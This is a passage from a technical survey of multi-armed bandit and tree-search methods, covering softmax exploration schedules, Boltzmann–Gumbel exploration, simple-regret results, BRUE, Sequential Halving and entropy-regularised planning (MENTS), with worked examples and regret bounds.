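which is logarithmic in n (their Theorem 2). The printed proof has a slip of a factor of two, because one step needs a temperature half as high in the second phase. Halving it repairs the argument without changing the order of the bound.

This schedule in effect explores almost uniformly and then commits to the apparent winner. With two arms, Δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000,000, the first phase takes about 120,000 pulls and incurs an expected regret of about 5,700, and then the temperature drops from 1 to 0.014 in a single step. UCB1 guarantees an expected regret of at most 1,106 over the whole million pulls. The player also has to know the gap and the number of pulls in advance. A schedule set for a gap of 0.01 would have a first phase of twelve million pulls.

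Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call this schedule non-monotone, but as printed its temperature only falls. Their summary claim that every monotone schedule behaves badly is therefore broader than what they prove, though later papers often repeat it. They also discuss an older schedule that adapts the temperature to keep every arm's probability at least 1/t at time t. Its regret is sublinear, but for arbitrarily small α > 0 there are problems on which it grows like n^(1−α).

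None of these schedules accounts for the uncertainty in each arm's average. Softmax gives the same probability to an arm that averages 0 after two pulls as to one that averages 0 after two thousand, although the first average is weak evidence and the second is nearly conclusive. A single temperature cannot be high for the first arm and low for the second. UCB1 avoids the problem because its bonus depends on each arm's number of pulls.

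### The Gumbel trick and a temperature for each arm

Softmax selection has an equivalent form that shows where the counts could enter. Draw an independent random number Zᵢ for each arm from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which P(Z ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)), and pull the arm with the largest

X̄ᵢ + τZᵢ

The probability that arm i wins is exactly its softmax probability. To see why, divide the scores by τ and write uᵢ = X̄ᵢ/τ. The score uᵢ + Zᵢ stays below x with probability exp(−e^(uᵢ−x)). Arm i wins with a score of x if every other score stays below x. Multiplying those probabilities by the density of arm i's own score gives

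e^(uᵢ−x) · exp(−S e^(−x)), where S is the sum of e^(uⱼ) over all arms

and integrating over x gives e^(uᵢ) / S, which is the softmax formula. This "Gumbel trick" also appears in game-playing agents, where it serves a different purpose.

In this form τ is the size of the noise, and it can differ between arms. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues propose Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, which replaces τ with C/√sᵢ, where sᵢ is the number of pulls of arm i and C is a constant. The noise on an arm then shrinks at the same rate as the statistical error of its average. The algorithm also adds about 0.58 to every Zᵢ, which gives arms with few pulls a small extra advantage.

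Suppose the better arm in the example above has given ten zeros in a row, and the other arm has been pulled many times. With C = 1/2, the noise on the better arm has scale 0.16, and the algorithm picks that arm with a probability of about 7% at every step until it tries the arm again, which happens soon. Under softmax with τₜ = 1/(3 ln t), the probability would be about 0.00003 after a thousand steps and a billionth after a million.

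If the noise in the rewards has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and C = σ, the regret of Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration is of order

Σ σ² ln²(nΔᵢ²/σ²) / Δᵢ, summing over the worse arms

The player doesn't need to know the gap or n. Rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition with σ = 1/2. If C is too small, the guarantee still holds but is weaker, because one of its terms is multiplied by exp(σ²/2C²), which is 1.6 at C = σ and nearly 3,000 at C = σ/4. A variant with a more robust estimate of the mean gives a similar bound for heavy-tailed rewards, as long as their second moment is bounded.

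The extra logarithm makes this bound worse than UCB1's for a fixed gap and a large n. For the worst possible gap, the regret is at most 200σ√(Kn) ln K, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the factor ln K cannot be removed. Ignoring constants, this worst-case bound is lower than UCB1's √(Kn ln n) at a million pulls with fewer than about 41 arms.

They also ran experiments with ten arms, a gap of 0.01 and a million pulls. Some softmax schedules did reasonably well when their parameters suited the problem. When they set the first 5,000 rewards of the best arm to zero, every standard softmax schedule failed to identify it, while UCB and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration still performed well, with Boltzmann–Gumbel slightly better. This is a stress test and does not show how often softmax fails in practice, because a run of zeros that long would essentially never happen by chance, whereas the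 12% in the example above comes from a single unlucky pull.

### Other ways to bring in the counts

Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration gives up one convenience of softmax, since its probabilities no longer have a simple formula. Bian and Jun (2021), in *Maillard Sampling*, analyse a rule that keeps one. Maillard had proposed it in a 2013 PhD thesis, with a proof that Bian and Jun could not verify. The rule pulls arm i with probability proportional to

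exp(−sᵢ D̂ᵢ² / 2σ²)

where D̂ᵢ is the difference between the highest average and the average of arm i. This is softmax with a separate temperature of 2σ²/(sᵢD̂ᵢ) for each arm. The arm with ten zeros, set against an average of 0.5, gets a probability of 0.7% at every step until the rule pulls it again. Bian and Jun prove that for rewards between 0 and 1 the leading term of the regret is ln n / (2Δᵢ) per worse arm, a sixteenth of the term in the UCB1 bound. An exact formula also helps anyone who wants to use the logged choices of one algorithm to estimate how well another would have done, because the usual estimators need the probability of each choice.

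Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also compare their algorithm with Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over the mean of each arm, draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the largest draw. The table lists the order of each regret bound, without constants and with σ = 1.

| Rule | Fixed gaps, per worse arm | Worst case over gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ below 1/(2 ln t) from the start | linear on some problems | linear |
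| UCB1 | ln n / Δᵢ | √(Kn ln n) |
| Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration | ln²(nΔᵢ²) / Δᵢ | √(Kn) ln K |
| Thompson sampling (Gaussian) | ln(nΔᵢ²) / Δᵢ | √(Kn ln K) |
| Maillard sampling | ln(nΔᵢ²) / Δᵢ | √(Kn ln n) |

A cruder approach keeps the softmax formula and forces some exploration. In *Almost Boltzmann Exploration*, Gupta, Kong and colleagues (2019) run softmax in cycles of doubling length and start cycle i by pulling every arm about c·i^α times. Regret is then of order K ln^(1+α) n for any α > 0, so a small α appears to improve on the ln² n of Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. But the part of the bound that does not depend on n contains the factor 2^4436 for a gap of 0.1 and c = α = 1, and a smaller α makes it larger. The algorithm did well in their experiments with very little forced exploration, which the bound does not explain.

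Another option is to apply softmax to scores that already include an uncertainty bonus. The proof in *B3O* (2026) uses this approach for Bayesian optimisation, where the player searches for the maximum of an unknown function and each arm is a possible input. If the temperature falls fast enough, then with high probability the input sampled at step t has a score within 1/√t of the best score. Over n steps, these shortfalls add up to at most 2√n, which is negligible compared with the regret of the upper-confidence rule itself. Softmax only adds randomness to the choice here, and the exploration comes from the bonus.

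### Softmax over learned scores

Much of the recent theory is about a different softmax algorithm, the stochastic gradient bandit. It keeps a score θᵢ for each arm instead of an average reward, and pulls arm i with probability pᵢ proportional to exp(θᵢ). After a reward Y, it raises θᵢ by λ(1 − pᵢ)Y if arm i was pulled and lowers it by λpᵢY otherwise, where λ is a fixed learning rate. The temperature stays at 1, but the scores can grow without limit, so the choices become less random over time. The learning rate, rather than the temperature, controls how quickly this happens.

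Mei, Dai and colleagues proved in *Small steps no more* (2025) that the algorithm converges to the best arm with probability one for any fixed learning rate λ. Their result does not bound the convergence time, and Baudry, Johnson and colleagues show in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (2025) that convergence can take very long. With two arms and rewards between −1 and 1, regret is logarithmic if λ is slightly below the gap Δ. If λ is above the gap, regret on some problems grows at least roughly as n^(1−Δ/λ), so λ = 2Δ can give regret of order √n. In their proof, an early run of bad luck pushes the best arm's probability below 1/(2n), after which the algorithm will probably not try it again within n pulls. Baudry and colleagues also show that a player who does not know the gap can keep regret below the order of √(n ln n) by setting λ = √(ln n / n).

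With more than two arms, the learning rate may have to be much smaller. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm on a problem with one best arm, one arm that is worse by a small Δ, and a larger group worse by 1. While the algorithm is discarding the bad group, the scores of the top two arms both rise, one faster than the other by chance, and one of them soon has nearly all the probability, before the algorithm has learned which is better. Unless the learning rate is at most of order Δ², regret on this problem is linear even for very large n.

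*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for the ordinary step-by-step algorithm if the learning rate λ is at most Δ² / (120 Δₘₐₓ ln(nK)), where Δ is the smallest gap and Δₘₐₓ the largest. For K = 10 arms, gaps from 0.1 to 1 and n = 1,000,000 pulls, this limit is about 0.000005, and the resulting regret bound is larger than the number of pulls. Lattimore calls the requirement disappointing and thinks the logarithm may be removable, but expects the Δ² to stay. As with the temperature schedules, a good setting depends on the gap, which the player does not know.

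### When plain softmax is good enough

The negative results rely on a problem with few arms, where losing the best one greatly increases regret. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, study problems with many arms. They draw the means of m arms at random from a distribution in which the fraction of arms within ε of the maximum possible mean is proportional to ε. With 400 arms and means spread evenly between 0 and 1, about four are within 0.01 of the top. The player pulls each arm once and then applies softmax to the averages, with a temperature that falls like 1/ln t. The expected regret, averaged over the random problems, is of order m + n/m up to logarithms. With about √n arms this is √n, which is nearly the best possible rate. If the rule abandons one good arm after a bad start, others are almost as good.

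In simulations with 20 arms and 50,000 pulls, softmax had an average regret of 604, compared with 102 for Thompson sampling and 1,056 for a greedy player, who always pulls the arm with the highest average. With 400 arms and 5,000 pulls, softmax had a regret of 398, slightly better than Thompson sampling's 444 and level with the greedy player. UCB1 did about ten times worse than the other rules across the whole range because it keeps returning to every arm. When good arms were rarer, the greedy player's regret rose ninefold with 50 arms but only 2.3-fold with 400.

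With many arms, part of softmax's regret comes from pulling each arm once. Overman and Bayati removed this part by starting every arm with an estimate of its mean. With 2,000 arms, 50,000 pulls and starting estimates equal to the true means, softmax had a regret of 77, compared with 908 for Thompson sampling using the same estimates. With noisy estimates, the regret was 174 for softmax and 1,166 for Thompson sampling. The noisy estimates did more harm with only 20 arms, where the regret was 588 for softmax and 123 for Thompson sampling.

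Softmax can also be the goal rather than a way to find the best arm. In *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration*, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2025) ask the player to pull arms in the proportions that softmax would give if the true means were known, and they measure regret as the distance between the player's distribution and this target. Near-optimal regret then requires little or no deliberate exploration, because the target gives every arm some of the pulls. As the target temperature falls to zero, the target concentrates on the best arm and the problem becomes the ordinary bandit, where exploration is necessary.

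## Why low regret during the search can mean a worse final choice

UCB1 and the cooling schedules for softmax are designed for low cumulative regret, but a planner needs low simple regret in its final recommendation. Bubeck and colleagues began studying simple regret after noticing this mismatch in Go programs such as MoGo, which ran a cumulative-regret algorithm at every tree node and then played a single real move.

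Low cumulative regret limits how bad the final choice can be on average. If a program recommends each arm with probability equal to its share of the pulls, its expected simple regret is exactly E[Rₙ] / n. Logarithmic cumulative regret therefore gives a simple regret of order ln n / n. Some algorithms make simple regret fall exponentially in n, but Bubeck and colleagues proved that an algorithm with logarithmic cumulative regret cannot.

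### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns arms that pay 0 or 1. Suppose an algorithm keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times some function ε(n) on every bandit of this kind. Take any three or more arms with different means, none of them equal to 1, and let Δ be the smallest gap. Then for some order of the arms and some constant D,

E[rₙ] ≥ (Δ / 2) · exp(−D ε(n))

whatever rule the algorithm uses for its recommendation. The order matters because an algorithm that always names arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 happens to be the best. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, shorten the result to rₙ ≥ exp(−C Rₙ), which drops the point about order.

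The proof constructs an unlucky run and shows that it is not rare enough.

1. The best arm, with mean μ₁, pays 0 on every pull. After s pulls this has probability (1 − μ₁)^s.
2. The algorithm cannot distinguish this arm from one that always pays 0. In a bandit with such an arm, each pull of it would cost μ₂, the second-highest mean. The regret guarantee therefore allows only about C ε(n) / μ₂ pulls of it on average, where C is the constant in the guarantee. So the best arm pays nothing in all n rounds with probability at least (1 − μ₁)^(C ε(n) / μ₂).
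3. By the same argument, the worst arm may also pay only zeros, with a probability that again shrinks exponentially in ε(n).
4. The best and the worst arm now look identical. If the algorithm favours one of them, it makes the wrong choice when they swap places. Averaged over both orders, it names the best arm at most half the time.

UCB1 shows the effect on two arms that pay 0 or 1, with means of 0.6 and 0.5. If the better arm pays only zeros, UCB1 pulls it about 8 ln n times and then recommends the other. This streak has probability n^−7.3, and the same event breaks the original proof for UCT. Under uniform sampling, the streak would have to last n/2 pulls, which has probability 0.4^(n/2). For n = 10,000, the two probabilities are about 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁰. At this budget, more likely events cause most of the errors of both planners, but the probability of the streak falls only polynomially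 in n under UCB1 and exponentially under uniform sampling.

With ε(n) = ln n, the lower bound on simple regret is a power of n. Cumulative regret can never exceed n, so no algorithm's simple regret can shrink faster than exponentially on every bandit. To reach that rate, an algorithm has to pull each arm a number of times proportional to n, but logarithmic cumulative regret allows only about ln n pulls of a worse arm.

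The two regrets conflict in how fast they can fall, but one algorithm can still make both small. Bubeck and colleagues convert any algorithm with vanishing simple regret into one with sublinear cumulative regret. In block t, the player makes one exploratory pull and then pulls the currently recommended arm t times. After n pulls, only about √(2n) have been exploratory, and the rest have followed recommendations that keep improving.

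### How to choose the arm to recommend

Bubeck and colleagues compare two search policies. Uniform sampling pulls the arms in turn. UCB(α) adds the bonus √(α ln t / s) to each average, and UCB1 is the case α = 2. They combine these policies with three rules for recommending an arm: the one with the highest average, the one with the most pulls, or one drawn at random in proportion to its pulls. The table gives the order of each upper bound on expected simple regret. The constant c depends on the gaps and differs between rows.

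| Search policy | Recommendation | Fixed gaps | Worst case over gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | highest average | e^(−cn) | √(K ln K / n) |
| UCB(α) | most pulls | n^(−2(α−1)) | √(αK ln n / n) |
| UCB(α) | highest average | n^(−c) | 1/√(ln n) |
| UCB(α) | random, by share of pulls | α ln n / n | √(αK ln n / n) |
| Best possible | any | e^(−cn) | √(K / n) |

Uniform sampling pulls every arm equally often, so the final choice has to be the arm with the highest average reward. If UCB(α) guides the search and the final choice is the most-pulled arm, a larger α raises the bound on cumulative regret and lowers the bound on simple regret, as the theorem would suggest.

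No algorithm has an exponential rate in the last column, because for any budget n there is a bandit whose gaps, about √(K/n), are too small for n pulls to detect reliably. An exponential rate therefore always depends on the gaps.

### What happens at ordinary budgets

After n pulls, uniform sampling has pulled each arm n/K times. It names a worse arm i only if that arm's average has caught up with the best arm's, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to exp(−Δᵢ² n/K). Expected simple regret is therefore at most

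Σ Δᵢ exp(−Δᵢ² n/K), summing over the worse arms

If nine of ten arms are worse than the best by 0.1, the bound after 1,000 pulls is 0.33, which is useless because even the worst recommendation loses only 0.1. The actual regret is lower. If the best arm has mean 0.5 and the others 0.4, uniform sampling with 1,000 pulls recommends a worse arm about a third of the time, for an average regret of about 0.03. With 10,000 pulls, the bound falls to about 0.00004.

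If UCB1 chooses the most-pulled arm at the end, its guarantee starts even later, at about 91,400 pulls for these ten arms. At that budget, its bound is 10⁻⁷, while the bound for uniform sampling is about 10⁻⁴⁰.

In simulations, however, UCB often does better than uniform sampling. Bubeck and colleagues ran two experiments with twenty arms, averaging over 10,000 runs. Results were mixed at small budgets, up to about 80 pulls in one experiment, but the UCB policies did better at moderate budgets. Recommending the arm with the highest average also worked better than recommending the most-pulled arm, although its bound in the table is weaker. They expect that this bound can be improved. Uniform sampling must eventually overtake UCB, but they did not see this happen. By then simple regret is often below computer precision, so they advise reading the lower bound as a statement about very large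 n.

UCB does well at these budgets because it soon concentrates on the better arms, while uniform sampling spends n/K pulls on each arm, however bad. Bubeck and colleagues also support this with their bounds, but the simulations are better evidence because the numbers in the bounds are far from practice. With 100 arms, one gap of 0.1, 98 gaps of 0.2 and α = 10, the UCB guarantee starts at about 1.5 million pulls, where the bound is about 10⁻⁷⁴, against 10⁻⁶⁸ for uniform sampling.

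In *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Audibert, Bubeck and Munos look for a rule that concentrates on good arms but whose probability of error still falls exponentially. They replace α ln t in the bonus with a constant a, fixed in advance. If a is of order ln n, the rule is essentially UCB1, and as a goes to infinity it becomes uniform sampling. The best value is about n/H₁, where H₁ is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all arms, using the smallest gap among the other arms for the best arm. The probability of error then falls like exp(−n/(18H₁)), up to a factor of 2nK.

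The corresponding quantity for uniform sampling is K/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap. With 100 arms, one gap of 0.1 and 98 gaps of 0.5, H₁ is 592 and K/Δ² is 10,000, so uniform sampling needs about 17 times as many pulls, ignoring constants. With only two arms, uniform sampling is optimal. The right value of a depends on H₁, which the player does not know. If the player sets a too low, they can stop sampling the best arm after an unlucky start, as with softmax that cools too fast.

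### Why the nodes below the root are different

If a search samples uniformly at every node of a tree and averages the rewards it finds, it can recommend the wrong action however large its budget. In the two-step problem, left leads to rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and right leads to 0.9 and 0.1. The averages converge to 0.55 for left and 0.5 for right, so the search recommends left, with a simple regret of 0.3.

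Feldman and Domshlak explain the difference by the search's goals at different nodes. At the root, the search only needs to identify the best action. At every node below, it must also estimate that action's value, because choosing an action at the node above requires comparing these values. Even if an oracle revealed the best action at every other node, that would not be enough to identify the best action at the root. Exploring widely helps to find the best action, but each trial of a worse one distorts the average used to estimate the node's value.

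Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, therefore use different rules at different depths. Their search picks the first action of each trial with a rule suited to simple regret and every later action with UCB. They propose two rules for the root:

- ½-greedy takes the action with the highest average half the time and one of the others at random otherwise. In a bandit with many arms, the error from arm i falls roughly like exp(−2Δᵢ²n/K), twice the exponent of uniform sampling.
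- UCB√ replaces ln n in the UCB bonus with √n. Its simple regret falls like exp(−c√n/2), where c is the constant in the bonus. This agrees with the theorem, because a worse arm now gets on the order of √n pulls.

These bounds hold for a single bandit with fixed means once n is large enough, and do not extend to the tree. In experiments, both rules had lower simple regret than UCB on bandits with 32 arms. Tolpin and Shimony also built two-level trees in which uniform sampling gives the misleading nodes a value of 0.5. On these trees, using either rule at the root generally beat UCT, by a larger margin with 64 root actions than with 16. In the sailing problem, where a boat crosses a lake in shifting winds, the mixed search did better than UCT and was less sensitive to the size of the exploration constant.

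They also tried sampling whichever root action seemed most likely to change the decision. For an action that is not currently the best, they estimate the value of another sample as

(1 − X̄_best) / (sᵢ + 1) · exp(−2(X̄_best − X̄ᵢ)² sᵢ)

The exponential is an upper bound on the probability that the action is really better. The fraction accounts for how much could be gained and how little one more sample changes an average. This rule beat all the others on trees with 32 root actions, but it has no guarantee.

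### BRUE: separating exploration from value estimation

Using UCB below the root keeps UCT's slow convergence there. Feldman and Domshlak first consider a planner that picks actions uniformly at random and credits each result to every complete plan that agrees with the actions taken. It converges at an exponential rate, but it has to keep a score for every plan. With two actions, two possible outcomes per action and five steps, there are about two billion plans.

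Their practical algorithm is BRUE (best recommendation with uniform exploration), which gives each trial one exploratory part and one part for estimating values.

1. The program chooses a switching depth, which cycles through H, H − 1, …, 1 from trial to trial.
2. Up to that depth, it picks actions uniformly at random.
3. After that depth, it takes the action with the highest estimate so far in each state.
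4. It updates only the last exploratory action, using the reward from that action onwards. Nothing higher up the tree changes.

When time runs out, the program recommends the root action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the two-step problem starts unluckily. Trial 1 switches after two steps, goes right and tries the 0.1 action in y. It updates only that action. Trial 2 switches after one step and goes right again. The program has tried only the 0.1 action in y, so it repeats that action, and the estimate for right becomes 0.1. Trial 3 explores two steps and finds the 0.9 action. Trial 4 goes right and takes the 0.9 action, which raises the estimate for right to 0.5. Every later update of right receives 0.9, so after m updates the estimate is 0.9 − 0.8/m. From the third update on, it is above 0.6, the most that left can score. The program keeps exploring the 0.1 action, but those trials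 no longer affect the estimate at the root.

The proof still has to deal with the biased, dependent payoffs that cause trouble for UCT. At the lowest layer, Hoeffding's inequality makes errors exponentially rare. One layer up, a payoff is biased only if the program picks a wrong action below. Uniform exploration keeps sending trials to every node, so the chance of such a mistake also falls exponentially. Feldman and Domshlak adapt the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, which covers sums of dependent variables, to this situation and carry the result up to the root. After n trials, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step,

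E[rₙ] ≤ H c · exp(−c′n)

where c and c′ depend on the horizon H, the number of actions K, the smallest probability p of any possible outcome, and the smallest gap d at the last step. No earlier tree search had an exponential rate for general Markov decision processes. Painter and colleagues later proved exponential rates for searches that select actions with softmax.

In the two-step problem, c is about 3 × 10⁸ and c′ about 0.000007, so the bound becomes informative only after about 2.7 million trials, even though the problem has just four endings. In general, the number of trials needed is of order (KH/(pd))^(κH²), for a constant κ slightly above 1. This is much smaller than the tower of exponentials that UCT can need, but far beyond any real budget when the horizon is long.

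Feldman and Domshlak tested BRUE on sailing problems with grids from 5 × 5 to 40 × 40, using 1,000 random starting states for each algorithm. UCT hardly improved with more planning time, even on the smallest grid. UCT with a ½-greedy rule at the root did much better on small grids, and BRUE did better still except when planning time was short. BRUE also overtook the other two on random game trees, and did so sooner on trees 16 moves deep than on trees 6 moves deep.

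BRUE's design gives it two weaknesses. Early updates bias its estimates, as the 0.8/m in the example shows. A variant called BRUE(α) therefore averages only the most recent fraction α of the results for each action, and a version with α = 0.9 and a looser update rule beat plain BRUE on the sailing problems. BRUE also divides its trials equally among all depths, which wastes effort when time is short and a good action near the root would be enough. Feldman and Domshlak concede that in many large problems a planner can hope to find a good action at best.

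### Sequential Halving

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced Sequential Halving, which concentrates on good arms without knowing the gaps. But the player must know the budget in advance.

1. Divide the budget equally among ⌈log₂ K⌉ rounds.
2. In each round, pull all remaining arms equally often.
3. At the end of the round, drop the half with the lower averages.
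4. Recommend the last arm left.

With ten arms and 1,000 pulls, there are four rounds of about 250 pulls. The player pulls each of ten arms 25 times, then each of five arms 50 times, each of three arms 83 times and each of two arms 125 times. The two finalists get 283 pulls each in total, compared with 100 under uniform sampling.

The probability of error falls like exp(−n/H₂), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. H₂ is the largest value of i/Δᵢ² over all arms except the best, where i is the arm's rank from best to worst. For ten arms with nine gaps of 0.1, H₂ is 1,000, the same as K/Δ² for uniform sampling, so the bound shows no advantage. For the example with one gap of 0.1 and 98 gaps of 0.5, H₂ is 400 and K/Δ² is 10,000.

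In many problems several arms are nearly as good as the best, and finding any of them is enough. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) bounds the probability that Sequential Halving returns an arm more than ε below the best, for every ε at once. Integrating this bound over ε shows that the expected simple regret is at most of order √(K/n), up to logarithmic factors. If the means are spread evenly, finding an arm within ε of the best with high probability takes on the order of 1/ε² pulls, however many arms there are, provided the budget is large enough to sample every arm. A variant in the same paper removes this condition by running Sequential Halving on random subsets of the arms, so it can work with fewer pulls than arms.

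Sagers, Winands and Soemers (2024), in *Anytime Sequential Halving in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested a tree search that uses Sequential Halving at the root and UCB1 at all other nodes. They played it against UCT in ten board games, with 150 games for each budget from 1,000 to 50,000 trials per move. On average it beat UCT, most clearly at small budgets, but the results varied widely between games. In Gomoku it won between 73% and 81% of games at every budget. In Hex it won 79% at 1,000 trials and about half at 30,000, and in Yavalath it won only 37% at 10,000. Each percentage has a margin of error of up to eight points.

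The researchers also tested plain ten-armed bandits, where UCB1 sometimes had lower simple regret than Sequential Halving, though UCB1's results varied more. This surprised them, but it fits the earlier finding that UCB does well at moderate budgets.

Many programs run without a budget set in advance, for example when a clock can stop them at any time. Sagers and colleagues therefore propose a version that makes repeated passes. Each pass starts with all the arms and pulls every arm once, then the better half two more times, the better quarter four more times, and so on. This version was about as strong as UCT in the board games, but generally weaker than the version with a fixed budget.

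The bandit guarantee for Sequential Halving assumes that each arm has a fixed mean, so it does not apply to a root whose payoffs drift as the search below improves. Programs that search with neural networks still use Sequential Halving at the root, notably in Gumbel search, but it does not always help. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) presents a method that runs many simulated paths in parallel, and its experiments showed no visible benefit from adding Sequential Halving at the root. One possible reason is that the later rounds force all the parallel paths onto the same few actions, which makes the paths less diverse.

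## Entropy-regularised search: MENTS and its variants

BRUE and Sequential Halving change how a search allocates its trials, but not its goal, which is to find the action with the highest expected reward. Entropy-regularised search also changes the goal, by adding a bonus to the reward at every step for acting randomly. *Maximum Entropy Monte-Carlo Planning* (Xiao, Mei and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first tree search of this kind, MENTS (Maximum Entropy for Tree Search). The probability that MENTS recommends the wrong action for this new goal falls almost exponentially with the number of trials, but the best action for the new goal can be a poor one for the original.

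### Reward plus entropy

The entropy of a policy π measures how random its choices are:

Ent(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), summing over the actions a

It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action, and ln K for one that picks all K actions equally often. For a single decision with action values Q(a), the regularised goal is to find the π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) + τ Ent(π)

The temperature τ sets how much randomness is worth. To solve the problem, define

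V = τ ln Σ exp(Q(a)/τ) and π_τ(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/τ)

The numbers π_τ(a) add up to 1 and are exactly the softmax probabilities. The second definition also means that Q(a) = V + τ ln π_τ(a). Substituting this into the goal turns it into

V − τ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_τ(a))

The remaining sum is the relative entropy between π and π_τ, which is zero if π = π_τ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore the softmax policy π_τ, and it achieves the soft value V. Softmax, which a bandit player uses to explore, is here the optimal policy for a different objective.

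The soft value is at least the highest Q(a) and at most τ ln K above it. If all K actions are worth v, it equals v + τ ln K, so a state with many good options has a higher soft value than a state with one. Over several steps, the soft values satisfy the usual equations with the maximum replaced:

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′), summing over next states s′

V_soft(s) = τ ln Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/τ), summing over actions a

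In the two-step problem, the soft values at τ = 0.1 are 0.631 for x, on the left, and 0.900 for y, on the right, close to the true values of 0.6 and 0.9. At τ = 1 they are 1.244 and 1.271, so right is only slightly ahead. At τ = 2 they are 1.937 and 1.926, so the search prefers left, although that loses 0.3 in real reward. The preference switches because acting randomly loses almost no reward in x, where the two rewards are similar, but a lot in y.

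### How MENTS searches

MENTS differs from UCT in its search policy and its backup. In state s it takes action a with probability

(1 − λ) exp((Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s))/τ) + λ/K, with λ = εK / ln(N(s) + 1)

Q̂ and V̂ are the current estimates of the soft values, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and ε is a constant that the user sets. Xiao and colleagues call this rule E2W (Empirical Exponential Weight). E2W is softmax with a small share λ of uniformly random choices, which shrinks very slowly. With four actions and ε = 0.1, λ is 9% after 100 visits, 4% after 10,000 and 3% after a million. When εK is large, the formula for λ exceeds 1 in the first few visits, so Painter and colleagues cap λ at 1 in their version.

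After each trial, MENTS uses the soft equations to recompute the estimates along the path, from the leaf back to the root. It sets Q̂ for the last action to its reward plus the evaluation of the new leaf, and Q̂ for each earlier action to its reward plus V̂ of the state it led to. If transitions are random, it averages V̂ over the next states, weighted by how often each one followed. When the search ends, MENTS recommends the root action with the highest Q̂.

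After the four trials that made UCT's averages misleading, MENTS with τ = 0.1 recommends right. It estimates left at 0.600 after the third trial and right at 0.900 after the fourth. At such a low temperature, the soft backup is nearly a maximum backup. The soft value also includes actions the search has not yet tried, at their starting estimate, which is normally zero. In the sailing problem, every step has a cost, so zero would be better than any possible outcome. Painter and colleagues therefore start the estimates at −200, the worst possible total.

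### Why the errors fall almost exponentially

Xiao and colleagues begin with a bandit in which the player has to estimate the soft value instead of finding the best arm. Suppose the player gives arm a a share w(a) of t pulls, and rewards have variance σ². The average for arm a then has variance σ²/(w(a)t). A small error in that average changes the soft value by π_τ(a) times as much, so for large t the estimated soft value has a variance of about

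(σ²/t) Σ π_τ(a)² / w(a)

The sum reaches its minimum of 1 when w(a) = π_τ(a). Pulling the arms in softmax proportions is therefore the best way to estimate the soft value, with a mean squared error of σ²/t regardless of the number of arms. Xiao and colleagues state the result for Σ exp(Q(a)/τ) rather than its logarithm. They prove that no algorithm can do better on every problem in the long run, and that E2W reaches this limit.

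In a tree, the soft backup removes the main cause of UCT's drift, because the soft value depends only on the estimates of the actions and not on how often the search tried each one. Errors also do not grow on the way up, because if every estimate at a node is within δ of the truth, the soft value is within δ too. The accuracy of the lowest layer therefore carries over to the next one, and so on up to the root. After n trials, for n large enough, the probability of recommending a wrong action is at most

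C n exp(−n / (ln n)³)

for some constant C that depends on the problem.

The cube of the logarithm arises because the uniform share guarantees each action on the order of t / ln t pulls, and the proof requires the averages to be accurate to about 1 / ln t. The exponent in a Hoeffding-type inequality is the number of pulls times the square of the accuracy, which gives t / (ln t)³. If C were 1, the bound would exceed 1 until about 5,500 trials and would drop below 1/n, the rate that Xiao and colleagues quote for UCT, only after about 19,000.

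### Converging to the wrong action

The theorem bounds the probability that MENTS misses the action with the highest soft value. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Maximum Entropy Monte-Carlo Planning* (2019), a reviewer pointed out that this action may not have the highest ordinary value and asked that the paper say so. The final paper argues that the two actions coincide if τ times the largest possible entropy is below the gap. This condition counts the entropy bonus of a single decision, but the bonuses of all later decisions add up.

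Painter and colleagues show the problem on a modified version of the ten-step D-chain. Stopping at once still gives 0.9, but going to the end gives 0.5 instead of 1, so the agent should stop immediately. Because the chain is deterministic, the soft value of continuing is τ ln Σ exp(reward/τ) over the ten endings that remain reachable. At τ = 1 this is 2.74, of which ln 10 = 2.30 comes from the number of endings alone. The soft value of stopping is only 0.9, so MENTS becomes increasingly likely to recommend continuing as its search budget grows. An agent that follows these recommendations to the end earns 0.5 instead of 0.9.

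| τ | Soft value of continuing | Soft value of stopping | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | 0.9 | continue (wrong) |
| 0.15 | 0.917 | 0.9 | continue (wrong) |
| 0.14 | 0.902 | 0.9 | continue (wrong) |
| 0.1 | 0.849 | 0.9 | stop |

In the row for τ = 0.14, MENTS still prefers to continue, although the bonus for a single decision between two actions is at most 0.097, less than the gap of 0.1. This contradicts the one-decision argument. Painter and colleagues found that MENTS failed on this chain at τ = 0.15, and the highest temperature they tried at which it succeeded was 0.1.

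They also prove a condition that is always sufficient. Over H steps, the entropy bonuses add between 0 and τH ln K to any action's value. If that sum is smaller than the smallest gap Δ anywhere in the problem, no worse action can overtake a better one. Their theorem asks for

τ ≤ Δ / (3H ln K)

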